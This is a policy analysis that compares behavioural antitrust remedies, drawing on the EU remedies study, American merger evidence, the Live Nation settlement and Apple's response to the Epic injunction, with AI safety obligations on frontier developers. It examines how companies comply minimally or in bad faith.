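# Designing AI safety obligations that resist minimal or bad-faith corporate compliance

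## What behavioural remedies and AI safety obligations have in common

Antitrust law, usually called competition law in Europe, forbids companies to fix prices with rivals or use a dominant position to shut them out. When a company breaks these rules, a court or competition authority decides on a remedy, meaning what the company must do besides paying any fine. Some remedies change what the company owns, while behavioural remedies leave it whole and tell it how to behave. Companies have sometimes complied with behavioural remedies with little change in the market.

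Governments now place similar obligations on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer may have to test its models, publish its safety plans or report accidents, but it keeps its models and its business. If some antitrust orders failed because they restricted a company's conduct but left its business intact, AI safety rules could fail for the same reason. The antitrust record is several decades longer, which gives researchers more cases to study.

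### Two kinds of remedy

A structural remedy changes what a company owns, usually by making it sell a business or an asset. A behavioural remedy is an order or binding promise that a company will act, or stop acting, in a stated way while keeping its assets and incentives. In the American case over Google's search engine, the court found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, and the Justice Department asked for a structural remedy that would make Google sell Chrome, its web browser. In September 2025 the judge refused and instead required Google, among other things, to share some of its search data with competitors, which is a behavioural remedy. Google kept Chrome and still had an incentive to limit how much the data would help those competitors.

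*The Proper Scope of Antitrust* (Bougette and Marty, 2025) divides behavioural remedies into prohibitions, which leave a firm free to do anything else, and positive obligations, which require it to do particular things for years for the benefit of competitors or other market participants. The paper treats positive obligations as much the heavier constraint. They are probably also harder to check. An official can verify a ban on exclusive contracts largely by reading the contracts. To verify that a company gives rivals access to its system on fair terms, the official must assess price, speed and technical quality, all of which the company may be adjusting from week to week.

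American enforcers have long preferred structural remedies, at least in their written policy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Policy Guide to Merger Remedies* (2004) states this preference in a heading. When the department replaced its merger guidance in 2020, *Justice Department Issues Modernized Merger Remedies Manual* described structural remedies as "clean and certain" and listed among their advantages that the government need not keep regulating the market afterwards. The department withdrew that manual in April 2022. Both documents concern mergers, where the companies have not yet combined and a sale is comparatively easy to arrange. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, also relies mostly on structural remedies in merger cases but mostly on behavioural ones in antitrust cases, according to *Structural vs. Behavioral Remedies* (2020), which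 describes the contrast as surprising.

America and Europe differ less in practice than in doctrine when they impose remedies on companies that already dominate a market. In the early 2000s, an appeals court overturned the order to break up Microsoft, and behavioural remedies replaced it. The judge in the Google case made a similar choice two decades later. Bougette and Marty, borrowing a phrase from the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, suggest that structural remedies in America now have mainly a "ritualistic threat value". Even people who distrust behavioural remedies therefore have to deal with them, because courts seldom order structural ones.

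### The legal forms

In the United States, a court imposes a remedy by injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Many government cases settle before that. The Justice Department and the company agree on terms, and the court enters them as its own judgment, called a consent decree.

A judge must decide whether a proposed consent decree is in the public interest before entering it. Congress imposed this requirement in the Tunney Act of 1974 because, as *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012) recounts, it feared that corruption might taint such settlements and that courts were approving them routinely. According to Collins's teaching slides for Georgetown's law school, the Justice Department must file a complaint, the proposed decree, and a "competitive impact statement" that describes the alleged violation and explains how the proposed terms address it. Under the U.S. Code (2011),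 the government must also begin publishing a summary of the terms in newspapers at least 60 days before the judgment takes effect, so that the public can comment before the court decides. Once the decree is entered, the company must obey it like any other injunction. If it doesn't, the court can hold it in civil contempt and order measures to compel obedience or compensate for the breach.

In the EU, the Commission both investigates and decides cases, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) gives the Commission these powers and provides for two main forms of decision.

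Article 7 governs prohibition decisions, in which the Commission finds that a company has infringed competition law and orders it to stop. The Commission may add behavioural or structural remedies if they are proportionate to the infringement and necessary to end it effectively. The Regulation allows a structural remedy only where no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or where an equally effective one would burden the company more. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* reports that most prohibition decisions contain no added remedy, which leaves the company to work out how to stop the infringement.

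Article 9 governs the commitments decision, which is closer to a settlement. The Commission sends the company a preliminary assessment of its concerns, and the company offers commitments to address them. Other market participants comment on the offer in a "market test". The Commission then makes the commitments binding and closes the case without concluding that the company broke the law. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

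These rules may change. The Commission consulted on revising the Regulation in 2025, and MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026.

The most important feature of these forms for compliance is who chooses the words. A court or the Commission settles the text of an injunction or a prohibition decision, whatever the company argues beforehand. In a consent decree or a commitments decision, the company helps to write the terms it must later obey. This gives it a chance to build in leeway, but also makes it awkward to argue afterwards that the terms were impossible to meet.

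### Obeying an order and achieving its purpose

Researchers who study remedies distinguish implementation from effectiveness. Implementation is whether the company did what the remedy's text required, and effectiveness is whether the remedy achieved the authority's purpose in imposing it.

Suppose a company sells fish and owns the only cold store in a fishing port, and has refused to store other sellers' catch. The authority orders it to "offer rival sellers storage space at its published prices", so that the rivals can compete with it at the morning auction. If the company publishes its prices and rents space to every rival who asks, it has implemented the order. The order is effective only if the rivals' fish reaches the auction in a condition to compete. The remedy can fail even if the company willingly obeys in full, because the rivals may have gone bankrupt before the case ended.

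Now suppose the company is less willing. Minimal compliance means doing the least that the words of an obligation can be read to require. The order does not mention opening hours, so the company admits rivals between ten at night and two in the morning, when its own staff don't need the loading doors. By the time the auction opens at six, the rivals' fish has been out of the cold for at least four hours. Bad-faith compliance means designing or presenting compliance to defeat the obligation's purpose. Here the managers look up the auction time, pick hours that will spoil the rivals' fish, and write to the authority that hygiene rules left them no choice.

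The posted hours and the condition of the fish are the same in both versions, so an inspector at the port would see no difference. The versions differ in why the managers chose those hours and what they told the authority, and the evidence for that is mostly in the company's own files. A rule that applies only to bad faith therefore requires the overseer to prove something the company is well placed to hide.

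Minimal compliance can sometimes be adequate, though. Had the order required storage "at the same hours and temperature as the company's own fish", the least the company could do would have come much closer to serving the order's purpose. An obligation resists minimal compliance to the extent that the least it requires still achieves its purpose. Bad faith is a harder problem, because a company that wants to defeat the order will look for another gap, perhaps by demanding more paperwork or answering the telephone slowly. Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?* describes this general weakness of behavioural remedies: without strong oversight, a company may exploit loopholes, delay, or follow the letter of a remedy while ignoring its spirit.

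How much a remedy's implementation and effectiveness can differ depends on what the authority was trying to do. The EU study measures a remedy against the objective in the decision that contained it, and describes three possible aims: stopping the conduct, preventing the company from repeating it or getting round the ban, and removing the damage to competition. If the aim is only to stop the conduct, a company that implements the remedy has also made it effective. If the aim is wider, a company can fully implement a badly designed remedy and change very little. For example, the Commission's 2004 order that Microsoft untie a product from Windows counts as fully implemented but not effective in the EU study's results, as presented in *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025).

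### Three kinds of AI safety obligation

AI safety obligations differ in who writes them and in whether the law stands behind them.

A voluntary pledge, a public promise that no statute requires a developer to make, is the legally weakest form of AI safety obligation. One current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. A pledge has no exact counterpart among the antitrust forms above, because even an Article 9 commitment, which the company offers voluntarily, becomes binding once the Commission accepts it.

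A second kind of obligation arises when a statute binds a developer to its own safety framework, a published document in which the developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The frameworks that large developers must publish under California's SB 53 are a current example. The closest antitrust equivalent is the commitments decision, which also turns a company's own words into a legal duty. But the Commission can reject commitments that do not meet its concerns, and it hears from competitors and customers before accepting any. A statute that makes frameworks binding need not give anyone the power to reject a weak one.

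The law itself specifies other duties, so the developer has no part in their final wording. SB 53 also includes a duty of this kind, to report critical safety incidents by set deadlines, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* sets out. These duties resemble an injunction more than a commitment. They still depend partly on the company's judgement, because someone inside it has to decide that an event was an incident before anyone reports it.

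### The shared problem

If the court had made Google sell Chrome, Google would have lost control over how the browser treats other search engines, and nobody would have needed to monitor how it used that control. Under an order to share data, by contrast, Google still gains if its competitors do badly, its engineers understand the data far better than any official does, and it decides how to hand the data over within the words of the order. Each of these three conditions would matter less without the others. An authority can hold a company to a plain rule if the company has no discretion, even if it has a motive to fall short. A company with plenty of discretion but no such motive will probably do roughly what the authority hoped.

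A frontier developer under a safety obligation seems to be in much the same position. Suppose it must test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. It still stands to gain just as much by releasing early. Its staff know which tests the model is likely to pass and how much work it would take to bring out a hidden capability, while a regulator may know only what the company reports. Unless the rule is very detailed, the developer also chooses the tests, the version of the model and how long testing lasts. It could run a short, easy set of tests and truthfully report that it had tested the model.

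Rapid change makes this worse. Bougette and Marty argue that in digital markets, the risk of a long-lasting obligation becoming ineffective or even counterproductive grows when the authority has poorer information and the market is more turbulent. AI models change at least as fast as those markets, and a testing rule that suits one generation of models may miss what the next can do.

The comparison is also open to doubt. An antitrust remedy usually binds one company, after the authority has investigated it and read its documents, whereas AI safety laws bind a whole class of developers in advance. The EU's Digital Markets Act has narrowed this difference by placing standing duties on the largest online platforms without requiring a finding that they broke competition law. A monopolist also has no reason of its own to want strong competitors, while a developer has at least some reason to avoid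 a disaster caused by its own model. Finally, success is harder to observe in AI safety. Officials can count the rivals who enter a market, but a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safety rule worked, since there might well have been none anyway.

The comparison therefore needs to be tested against the cases, and much depends on why behavioural remedies failed where they did. If they failed mainly because decisions came years too late, after the rivals had gone, people drafting AI rules can learn about speed from the antitrust record but not much else. If they failed mainly because companies had the motive, knowledge and freedom to comply in ways that changed little, AI safety obligations already in force probably have the same weakness.

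## How often behavioural antitrust remedies have worked

In February 2025 the European Commission published the first systematic study of how well its antitrust remedies had worked. The American evidence is older and mostly about mergers, and economists disagree about what it shows. Both the study and the American evidence suggest that behavioural remedies often fall short of their purpose. But the samples are very small, and in several of the European cases the company did everything the remedy's text required.

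### The European Commission's study

*Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues, 2025) begins with a catalogue of the 108 non-cartel antitrust decisions that the Commission adopted from January 2003 to December 2022. Of these, 57 were prohibition decisions and 51 were commitments decisions. Only 12 of the prohibition decisions added a remedy to the order to stop the infringement, and only one of those remedies was structural. Of the commitments decisions, 38 contained behavioural remedies, six contained structural remedies and seven contained both, according to *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies* (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, 2025).

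The researchers then chose 12 cases to examine closely. They dropped decisions that courts had annulled or were still reviewing, which left seven prohibition decisions with remedies and 49 commitments decisions. They chose the five prohibition decisions they considered most important. They ranked the commitments decisions by measures such as length, downloads from the Commission's website and the space given to remedies in the press release, then chose seven high-ranking ones across a range of industries, dates and remedy types. The Microsoft case contained two remedies, so the 12 cases cover 13 remedies.

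The team relied mainly on 60 oral or written interviews with the Commission officials who had handled the cases, the companies bound by the decisions, other firms in the same markets, and monitoring trustees (outsiders who check that a company carries out a remedy). It also interviewed 17 scholars, practitioners and officials about remedies in general. NERA, one of the consultancies on the team, had earlier advised on the Microsoft case and took no part in assessing it.

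The table gives the study's verdicts, as Arenas presents them, in order of date. "Mixed" means a behavioural remedy with structural elements.

| Case and year | Decision | What the remedy required | Type | Implemented? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2004) | Prohibition | Untie a product from Windows | Behavioural | Fully | No |
| Microsoft (2004) | Prohibition | Give rivals technical information | Behavioural | Partly | Partly |
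| Mastercard (2007) | Prohibition | Cap card fees between banks | Behavioural | No | No |
| Rambus (2009) | Commitments | Cap patent royalties | Behavioural | Fully | Partly |
| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia (2010) | Commitments | Release airport slots | Mixed | Partly | Partly |
| ENI (2010) | Commitments | Sell assets | Structural | Fully | Partly |
| E-books (2012) | Commitments | Change contracts | Behavioural | Fully | Partly |
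| Deutsche Bahn (2013) | Commitments | Open infrastructure to rivals and separate operations | Mixed | Fully | Fully |
| Motorola (2014) | Prohibition | Remove contract clauses | Behavioural | Fully | Fully |
| ARA (2016) | Prohibition | Sell a business or assets | Structural | Fully | Fully |
| AB InBev (2019) | Prohibition | Label beer in several languages | Behavioural | Fully | Fully |
| Broadcom (2020) | Commitments | Remove contract clauses | Behavioural | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
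| Aspen (2021) | Commitments | Cap prices | Behavioural | Fully | Fully |

The researchers reached a firm verdict on every remedy except Broadcom's. Companies fully implemented nine of the other 12, but only five were fully effective. Of the eight purely behavioural remedies among the 12, three were fully effective, three were partly effective and two did not work at all.

*Fixing the fix?*, a practitioners' post on Wolters Kluwer's competition blog, calls these results "sobering" and blames behavioural remedies in particular.

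### Poor design and disobedience

Seven remedies were not fully effective. In three cases (Microsoft's technical information, Mastercard's fees and the airlines' slots), the companies had not done everything the remedy's text required. In the other four, the companies had complied fully, so heavier penalties for non-compliance would have made no difference. Two of the study's researchers infer on Wolters Kluwer's blog that remedies have not always been designed to suit their objectives.

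For example, the Commission suspected Rambus, a patent-holding company, of misleading an industry body into adopting a standard that relied on its patents, then charging excessive royalties. Rambus agreed to cap the royalties and complied. By then the market had adapted to its pricing, and prices fell less than the Commission had hoped. Better wording of the commitment could hardly have made up for the delay. ENI's structural remedy also fell short after full implementation, so poor design is not limited to behavioural remedies.

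Minimal compliance also counts as full implementation, so these four cases don't show that the companies acted in good faith, and the table cannot show how often minimal compliance caused a failure. Some of these results may well have come from a loosely worded remedy combined with a company looking for gaps.

The three behavioural remedies that fully worked required Motorola to remove contract clauses, AB InBev to print labels in several languages, and Aspen to cap its prices. An official can check these by reading the contract or label, or by comparing the price with the cap. Microsoft's technical documentation was much harder to judge, and the study found it incomplete and unusable at first. But some remedies that were easy to check also failed, including Mastercard's price cap and the contract changes in the e-books case.

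The table also offers weak evidence about obligations that companies help to write. Companies fully implemented five of the six commitments with a firm verdict, and four of the six remedies that the Commission imposed. Yet only two of the commitments were fully effective, compared with three of the imposed remedies. Companies would produce this pattern if they offered promises they could keep without changing their business much. The same pattern would be worrying in AI developers' safety frameworks. But with only six remedies on each side, it could easily be chance, and none of the commitments failed completely, whereas two of the imposed remedies did.

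### How much the European sample can show

Three successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76% (95% confidence interval), even if the cases had been drawn at random. They were deliberately chosen for their prominence, and prominent cases may be harder than average. The table also provides little evidence about which type of remedy works better. Two of the four structural or mixed remedies were fully effective, and a single different verdict would have put that group behind the behavioural one.

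Success tracked a remedy's date much more closely than its type. None of the seven remedies from 2004 to 2012 was fully effective, while all five with a firm verdict from 2013 onwards were. The researchers take this as a sign that the Commission has improved. If they are right, the older failures overstate the risk that a carefully drafted obligation would fail today.

There are less encouraging explanations. The later remedies had less time to fail, and Aspen's obligations were still in force when the researchers assessed them. The researchers also had to leave out three decisions against Google from the late 2010s because courts were still reviewing them. Google is a powerful technology company and contested the Commission's findings, so those cases might have been among the hardest tests of the Commission's newer practice.

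A remedy's effect is also hard to isolate. If prices stay low after a decision, the remedy may have kept them low, or the original conduct may never have done much harm. In prohibition decisions, the order to stop and the added remedy take effect together, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot easily separate the two. They considered a more rigorous quantitative method, but it would have limited them to far fewer cases. They therefore relied heavily on interviews for their verdicts, and many interviewees had an interest in the answer, including the officials who designed the remedies and the companies that had to obey them.

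Even interviews could not establish whether Broadcom's commitments had made any difference. The company had formally complied, but there was no monitoring trustee, and the main firms in the market declined to comment on the commitments' effect. Without outside monitoring, a government could be equally unable to tell whether an AI safety obligation had worked.

### What American mergers add

Most of the relevant US evidence comes from mergers. An agency may allow a merger on condition that the companies sell part of the combined business (a divestiture) or accept a behavioural remedy, which American writers usually call a conduct remedy. The economist John Kwoka produced the best-known figures against conduct remedies.

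Kwoka collected about 50 studies of completed mergers, which gave about 120 price results for individual products (Kwoka 2018). Most such studies compare the change in the merged companies' prices with the change in prices for similar products that the merger did not affect. Kwoka then used public records to find out whether an agency had imposed a remedy and what kind it was. A fully effective remedy should leave no net price increase. On average, prices rose by 7.2% across all the mergers, by 7.1% in those with a divestiture and by 16.0% in those with a conduct remedy.

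Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, attacks these figures. Vita is an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies whose merger decisions Kwoka criticises, but the objections are serious:

- The 7.1% figure rests on six mergers and the 16.0% figure on four. Kwoka later conceded that three cases in the sample did not belong there, because the underlying studies had not examined the effect of the remedy.
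- Kwoka gives no standard errors, the usual measure of how far an average might be off by chance. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the gap between the two kinds of remedy is real.
- The averages give imprecise estimates as much weight as precise ones. Kwoka replied that the usual weighting method was not feasible for studies of this kind, and Vita lists several economic papers that use it.

The comparison would be hard to interpret even with a larger sample, because agencies do not assign remedies at random, and mergers that end with conduct remedies may differ from the rest in ways that affect prices. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) examined a comprehensive set of mergers among American makers of packaged consumer goods and found an average price effect between -0.6% and 1.0%, depending on the method. It covered only one sector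 and did not test remedies, but its result suggests that Kwoka's 7.2% average partly reflects which mergers economists had chosen to study. Kwoka's figures are some evidence that conduct remedies do worse than divestitures, but not enough to estimate precisely how much worse.

Research on the remedies themselves is even scarcer. Osinski, also an FTC economist, knew of only three retrospective studies of merger remedies when writing *Defining Remedy Success* (2020), and all three concerned divestitures. Osinski points out that whether a remedy counts as a success can depend on the standard used. When two casino companies merged in 2013, the FTC made them sell a casino in St. Louis. That casino did worse after the sale, so the remedy may not have fully replaced the lost competition. But gambling across the city's casinos increased without a notable rise in the merged company's prices, so customers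 seem to have gained from the deal as a whole.

The FTC's own review of merger remedies from 2006 to 2012 is more favourable to behavioural remedies. It reported that the remedies in vertical mergers had achieved their goals (FTC, 2017). A vertical merger joins companies at different stages of supply, such as a wholesaler and a shop. The usual worry is that the merged company will cut off its rivals or misuse what it learns about them. Many of the remedies are firewalls, rules that keep one part of a company from seeing another part's information. For example, when the owner of the office-supplies seller Staples bought a wholesaler that also supplied Staples's competitors, the FTC restricted Staples's access to information about those competitors.

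This result is evidence against the view that behavioural remedies generally fail, but it is narrower than it sounds. The FTC was assessing its own work. According to Osinski, its criteria in vertical cases included whether the companies had effectively monitored and enforced the remedies. In the EU study's terms, that is closer to implementation than to effectiveness. The two may be similar for a firewall, since its purpose is to keep certain people from seeing certain information. The same may be true of some narrow AI safety duties, such as restricting who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

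### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

Live Nation, a concert promoter and venue owner, merged with the ticket seller Ticketmaster in 2010. One fear was that the merged company would withhold concerts from venues that used another ticket seller. The Justice Department let the merger proceed under a consent decree whose terms included a ban on such retaliation. In late 2019 the department alleged that Live Nation had repeatedly broken the decree, and the court extended and amended it soon afterwards. *Conduct Remedies, With 2020 Hindsight* (Kwoka, 2020) treats the amendment as an example of agencies continuing to rely on conduct remedies after experience had shown their limits.

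The department and a large group of states sued Live Nation for monopolisation in 2024. The department agreed to settle in March 2026, one week into the trial. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) sets out the terms. Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, and the ban on retaliation would run for another eight years. The company would sell 13 venues and limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years. It would also cap Ticketmaster's service fees at 15% at the amphitheatres it owns and let outside promoters there sell up to half their tickets through rival platforms.

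A coalition of 33 states and Washington, D.C. continued the case without the department. On 15 April 2026 the jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues and that Live Nation had illegally monopolised the market for large amphitheatres. It put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket.

The Tunney Act requires the judge to decide whether the settlement is in the public interest, and by late November 2026 he had not done so. In October Live Nation disclosed that it had been in contact with the White House before the deal, including a call between President Trump and the company's chief executive. The states want the judge to examine these contacts. If the verdict survives Live Nation's challenges, a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027, and the states will ask the judge there to separate the two companies. Appeals could last into 2028.

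The jury's verdict bears on how well the decree worked, though the jury was not deciding whether Live Nation had obeyed it. The decree was meant to protect competition in ticketing, and it had been in place for well over a decade when the jury found an illegal monopoly there. It may still have prevented something worse, and nobody can know what would have happened if the government had blocked the merger.

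Some of Live Nation's rivals expect the new terms to fail as well. ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) reports that SeatGeek, a competing ticket seller, told the court that venues feared losing Live Nation's concerts if they switched ticket sellers, and that it had offered them "retaliation insurance". If venues wanted such insurance while a court order forbade retaliation, they can't have had much faith in the order. AEG, another competitor, estimates that Ticketmaster would keep control of about 6,500 of the 7,500 events held each year at major venues, and that the settlement would open only about 170 more to rivals. Both companies would gain from a breakup, so their forecasts should be treated with some caution.

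### The case for behavioural remedies

Courts may not grant structural remedies, and those remedies may not work either, although critics often compare behavioural remedies with a clean structural solution. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, Crandall (2001) found only four or five instances, in more than a century of American cases, of structural relief against companies that had gained their position without mergers or conspiracy, and argues that the remedies failed.

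Divestitures in merger cases have a mixed record too. Osinski recalls that after two large American mergers, Albertsons with Safeway and Hertz with Dollar Thrifty, the buyers of the divested assets soon went bankrupt and the merged companies took some of the assets back. In Kwoka's figures, prices rose almost as much after mergers with divestitures as after mergers in general. The European Commission's 2005 study of merger remedies, which in the EU are mostly structural, found them effective in only 57% of cases, according to Kar and colleagues. Kwoka writes in *Revisiting Structural Remedies* that American enforcers had become so dissatisfied with both structural and behavioural remedies that they preferred to block harmful mergers outright, which isn't an option when a company is already dominant.

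Full effectiveness is also a demanding standard, and six of the eight behavioural remedies in the EU study were at least partly effective. Rambus's cap lowered prices, though by less than the Commission wanted. Mastercard's remedy failed on both measures, but Arenas credits the case with helping to bring about a 2015 EU regulation on card fees. Lawmakers can learn from a failed remedy what a general rule needs to contain.

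Defenders can also point to speed. The Justice Department told the judge that its Live Nation settlement would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. Appeals could last into 2028, so speed is a reasonable argument for accepting an imperfect remedy now, provided the remedy changes how Live Nation treats venues.

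These arguments make a good case for behavioural remedies where the alternative is a long fight over a breakup, but they are a much weaker defence of badly designed ones. For AI safety, how well a remedy is designed probably matters more than whether it is behavioural or structural, because making a developer sell part of its business would not in itself make its models safer.

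## Why minimal compliance pays: Apple's App Store as a worked case

Good design is hard partly because a company has reason to look for gaps in any order that costs it money. The European study was based mainly on interviews, so it offers little evidence of how companies do this. There is better evidence for one behavioural remedy, a court order about Apple's App Store, where iPhone users get their apps. In 2024 a federal judge in California made Apple hand over the documents in which its managers had worked out how to respond to the order.

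### The company's calculation

Suppose a company can evade an obligation instead of complying fully. Evasion earns it g dollars a month for T months, and a penalty of F dollars then follows with probability p. If the company cares only about its expected profit, evasion pays when:

gT > pF

The gain g is the monthly profit from evading minus the monthly profit from complying. For a company that must let customers pay elsewhere, g is only the profit it would lose by complying, not everything it earns from payments.

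The time T runs from the day the obligation takes effect until someone makes the evasion stop. It includes the months rivals spend gathering evidence, the months a judge spends hearing it, and any appeal during which the conduct continues.

The probability p is the chance that the company is penalized. It can be much lower than the chance of detection, because a court may accept the company's reading of the rule even when everyone knows what the company is doing. The penalty F is everything the company loses if it is penalized, including fines, damages, legal costs and harsher terms in future.

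The formula is a simple version of the theory of deterrence in economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as a choice with an expected cost. Suppose evasion earns $10 million a month for two years and the penalty is $300 million. Although the penalty exceeds the $240 million gain, evasion still pays unless the company thinks the chance of a penalty is above 80%. If the authority could stop the conduct after six months, the gain would be only $60 million, and a 20% chance of the same penalty would cancel it out. Cutting T from two years to six months has the same effect as making the penalty four times larger.

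Discounting makes evasion more attractive, because the gains arrive every month and the penalty comes at the end. At a monthly discount rate r, evasion pays when:

g × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r > pF / (1 + r)^T

Discounted at 1% a month, the gains in the example are worth about $212 million at the outset and the penalty about $236 million. The company now prefers to comply only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above about 90%.

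Reputation usually discourages evasion. A company that evades an order may lose customers and staff, and judges may stop giving it the benefit of the doubt. The simplest way to include this damage is to add its expected value to F. But a company may also worry about looking weak. Gadget Hacks reports that Apple told the US Supreme Court that regulators around the world were watching its American case to decide what commission it could charge in their markets. If Apple believed that, holding out in the United States also protected its revenue abroad, and g was larger than an estimate based on American sales alone.

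The formula treats the four terms as fixed, but the company can influence all of them. For example, a bolder evasion will usually raise both the gain and the chance of a penalty. The formula also treats the company as one person, although in practice a manager may get credit for this year's revenue and leave before the penalty arrives. It has no term for honest mistakes about what a rule means, or for managers who obey a costly rule because they think they should. The formula can therefore show when a company has a financial motive to evade, but not whether it will.

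### Creative compliance

A company that ignored an order would keep the whole gain but would almost certainly face a penalty. It may do better by keeping most of the gain through conduct it can argue is legal. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how British companies dealt with accounting and tax rules, called this "creative compliance" in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). They meant the use of law to escape legal control without breaking a rule.

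One of their subjects was off-balance-sheet finance. British law required a group of companies to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts, and it defined a subsidiary largely by share ownership and control of the board. Companies therefore set up businesses that they controlled in practice but fell just outside the definition. These businesses' debts stayed out of the group's accounts, which made the group look financially healthier to investors than it was.

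In the formula, creative compliance mainly lowers p. If the authority accepts the literal reading, there is no breach and no penalty. If it objects, it may have to rewrite the rule, and the company's advisers can then look for gaps in the new version. McBarnet and Whelan thought narrow, literal interpretation of rules made creative compliance easier.

Their research concerned general rules, which many companies and their advisers can study for years. A court order is harder to evade in some ways. It binds a named company, and the judge who wrote it also decides whether the company has obeyed and can demand to see its files. Apple's case is a useful test of whether those advantages are enough to prevent minimal compliance.

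### The 2021 order and Apple's two proposals

When someone buys a digital item inside an iPhone app, Apple usually takes 30% of the price and passes the rest to the app's developer. For years it also barred developers from using their apps to direct customers to other ways of paying, a restriction lawyers call an anti-steering rule. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020.

After a 2021 trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but held that the anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law because it kept users from making informed choices. She called this an "incipient" antitrust violation. The resulting injunction works like an antitrust remedy, though strictly it enforces unfair competition law. Apple kept the App Store, its commission on in-app purchases and its incentive to have customers pay inside apps.

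The injunction is 75 words long, according to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to overturn the later contempt finding. The petition also points out that the injunction's key phrase comes almost word for word from Apple's own guidelines. Apple could no longer prohibit developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that lead customers to other ways of paying. The injunction did not mention commissions. Apple had never charged one on purchases outside an app, because it had never allowed apps to link to them.

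Appeals delayed the injunction until 17 January 2024. Courts had approved the delay, so it was not evasion, but Apple used some of the time to plan its response. Smith (2025) describes what happened in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, written for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

In May 2023, Apple considered two proposals for purchases that customers reached through a link. Under the first, it would charge no commission but restrict what the links could say, how they looked and where they appeared. Under the second, it would lift most of those restrictions and charge a 27% commission. After studying how each would affect its revenue, Apple combined the second proposal's commission with the first proposal's restrictions.

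Either proposal alone might have been useful to developers, since one would have given them a free but awkward link and the other a convenient link with a high fee. The combination gave them an awkward link with a high fee.

### What a developer keeps from a $10 sale

Apple got 27% by subtracting 3% for the cost of handling the payment from its usual 30%. According to Smith, Apple believed this discount was too small for many developers to want links, because processing a payment would cost them more than 3%.

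A hypothetical $10 sale shows the effect, assuming that the developer pays the standard 30% commission on in-app sales, that processing an outside payment costs 3.5%, and that a buyer who gives up on the way to the developer's website does not come back.

On a $10 sale in the app, the developer keeps $7.00. Through a link, it pays Apple $2.70 and the payment processor $0.35, which leaves $6.95, five cents less even if no buyer drops out. To keep $7.00, the developer would have to charge about $10.07 on its website. The judge had wanted users to find out about lower prices elsewhere, but under these terms a developer had to either charge more through a link or earn less per sale.

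Some buyers will also drop out, which Apple's staff called "breakage". They calculated that beyond a certain level of breakage, a developer would lose more from missing sales than it saved in commission. With no commission, the developer in the example keeps $9.65 from each completed sale. If a share b of buyers drop out, it keeps an average of $9.65 × (1 − b) per buyer, which falls to $7.00 when b is about 27.5%. If more buyers than that drop out, the developer earns less by using the link, even when Apple charges no commission on it.

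The table combines the two effects. The last column gives the highest commission at which a sale through a link would leave the developer no worse off than a sale in the app.

| Buyers who drop out | Developer keeps, no commission | Developer keeps, 27% commission | Break-even commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.65 | $6.95 | 26.5% |
| 10% | $8.69 | $6.26 | 18.7% |
| 20% | $7.72 | $5.56 | 9.0% |
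| 27.5% | $7.00 | $5.04 | 0% |

Moderate versions of both measures would also have made the link pointless. If a tenth of buyers drop out, a 19% commission is enough, although neither figure looks extreme by itself. An authority that examined the fee and the link design separately could approve each and still end up with an order that changed nothing.

The developer's loss would be smaller if some buyers who gave up on the website returned and paid in the app. Some developers might also accept a small loss to deal with their customers directly. A lower commission rate does not help much, though. Apple says its commissions are 15% to 30% on purchases in the app and 12% to 27% on those through a link. A developer paying the lowest rates would keep $8.50 in the app and $8.45 through a link, so it would lose the same five cents.

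The judge found no evidence that any developer had sent customers to its own payment page and paid Apple the 27%. At the first hearing, in May 2024, Apple had no adoption figures and no evidence that any large developer was willing to accept the terms. The programme was only four months old, and some developers may have been waiting to see what the court would do. Still, Apple's own analysis had predicted that developers would not take up the offer.

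### The links and the warning screen

Apple's restrictions covered almost every feature of a link that could affect whether someone used it. Smith describes them in detail:

- A link had to be plain text. The developer could put a shape around it only if the shape's background matched the page, which made the shape invisible.
- The wording had to follow one of five templates.
- The link could appear only once in the app, and never on a page where the user could buy through Apple.
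- The link had to lead to a fixed web address, so it could not log users in automatically.
- Developers in two Apple programmes for video and news apps, which carry a lower commission, could not use links at all.

A user who found and tapped the link saw a full-page warning stating in large, bold type that they were about to go to an external website, and that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases there. Apple's staff had chosen the words "external website" because they sounded "scary". They also used the developer's name instead of the app's name to make the screen "even worse". Apple required no such warning in apps that sold physical goods, on which it takes no commission.

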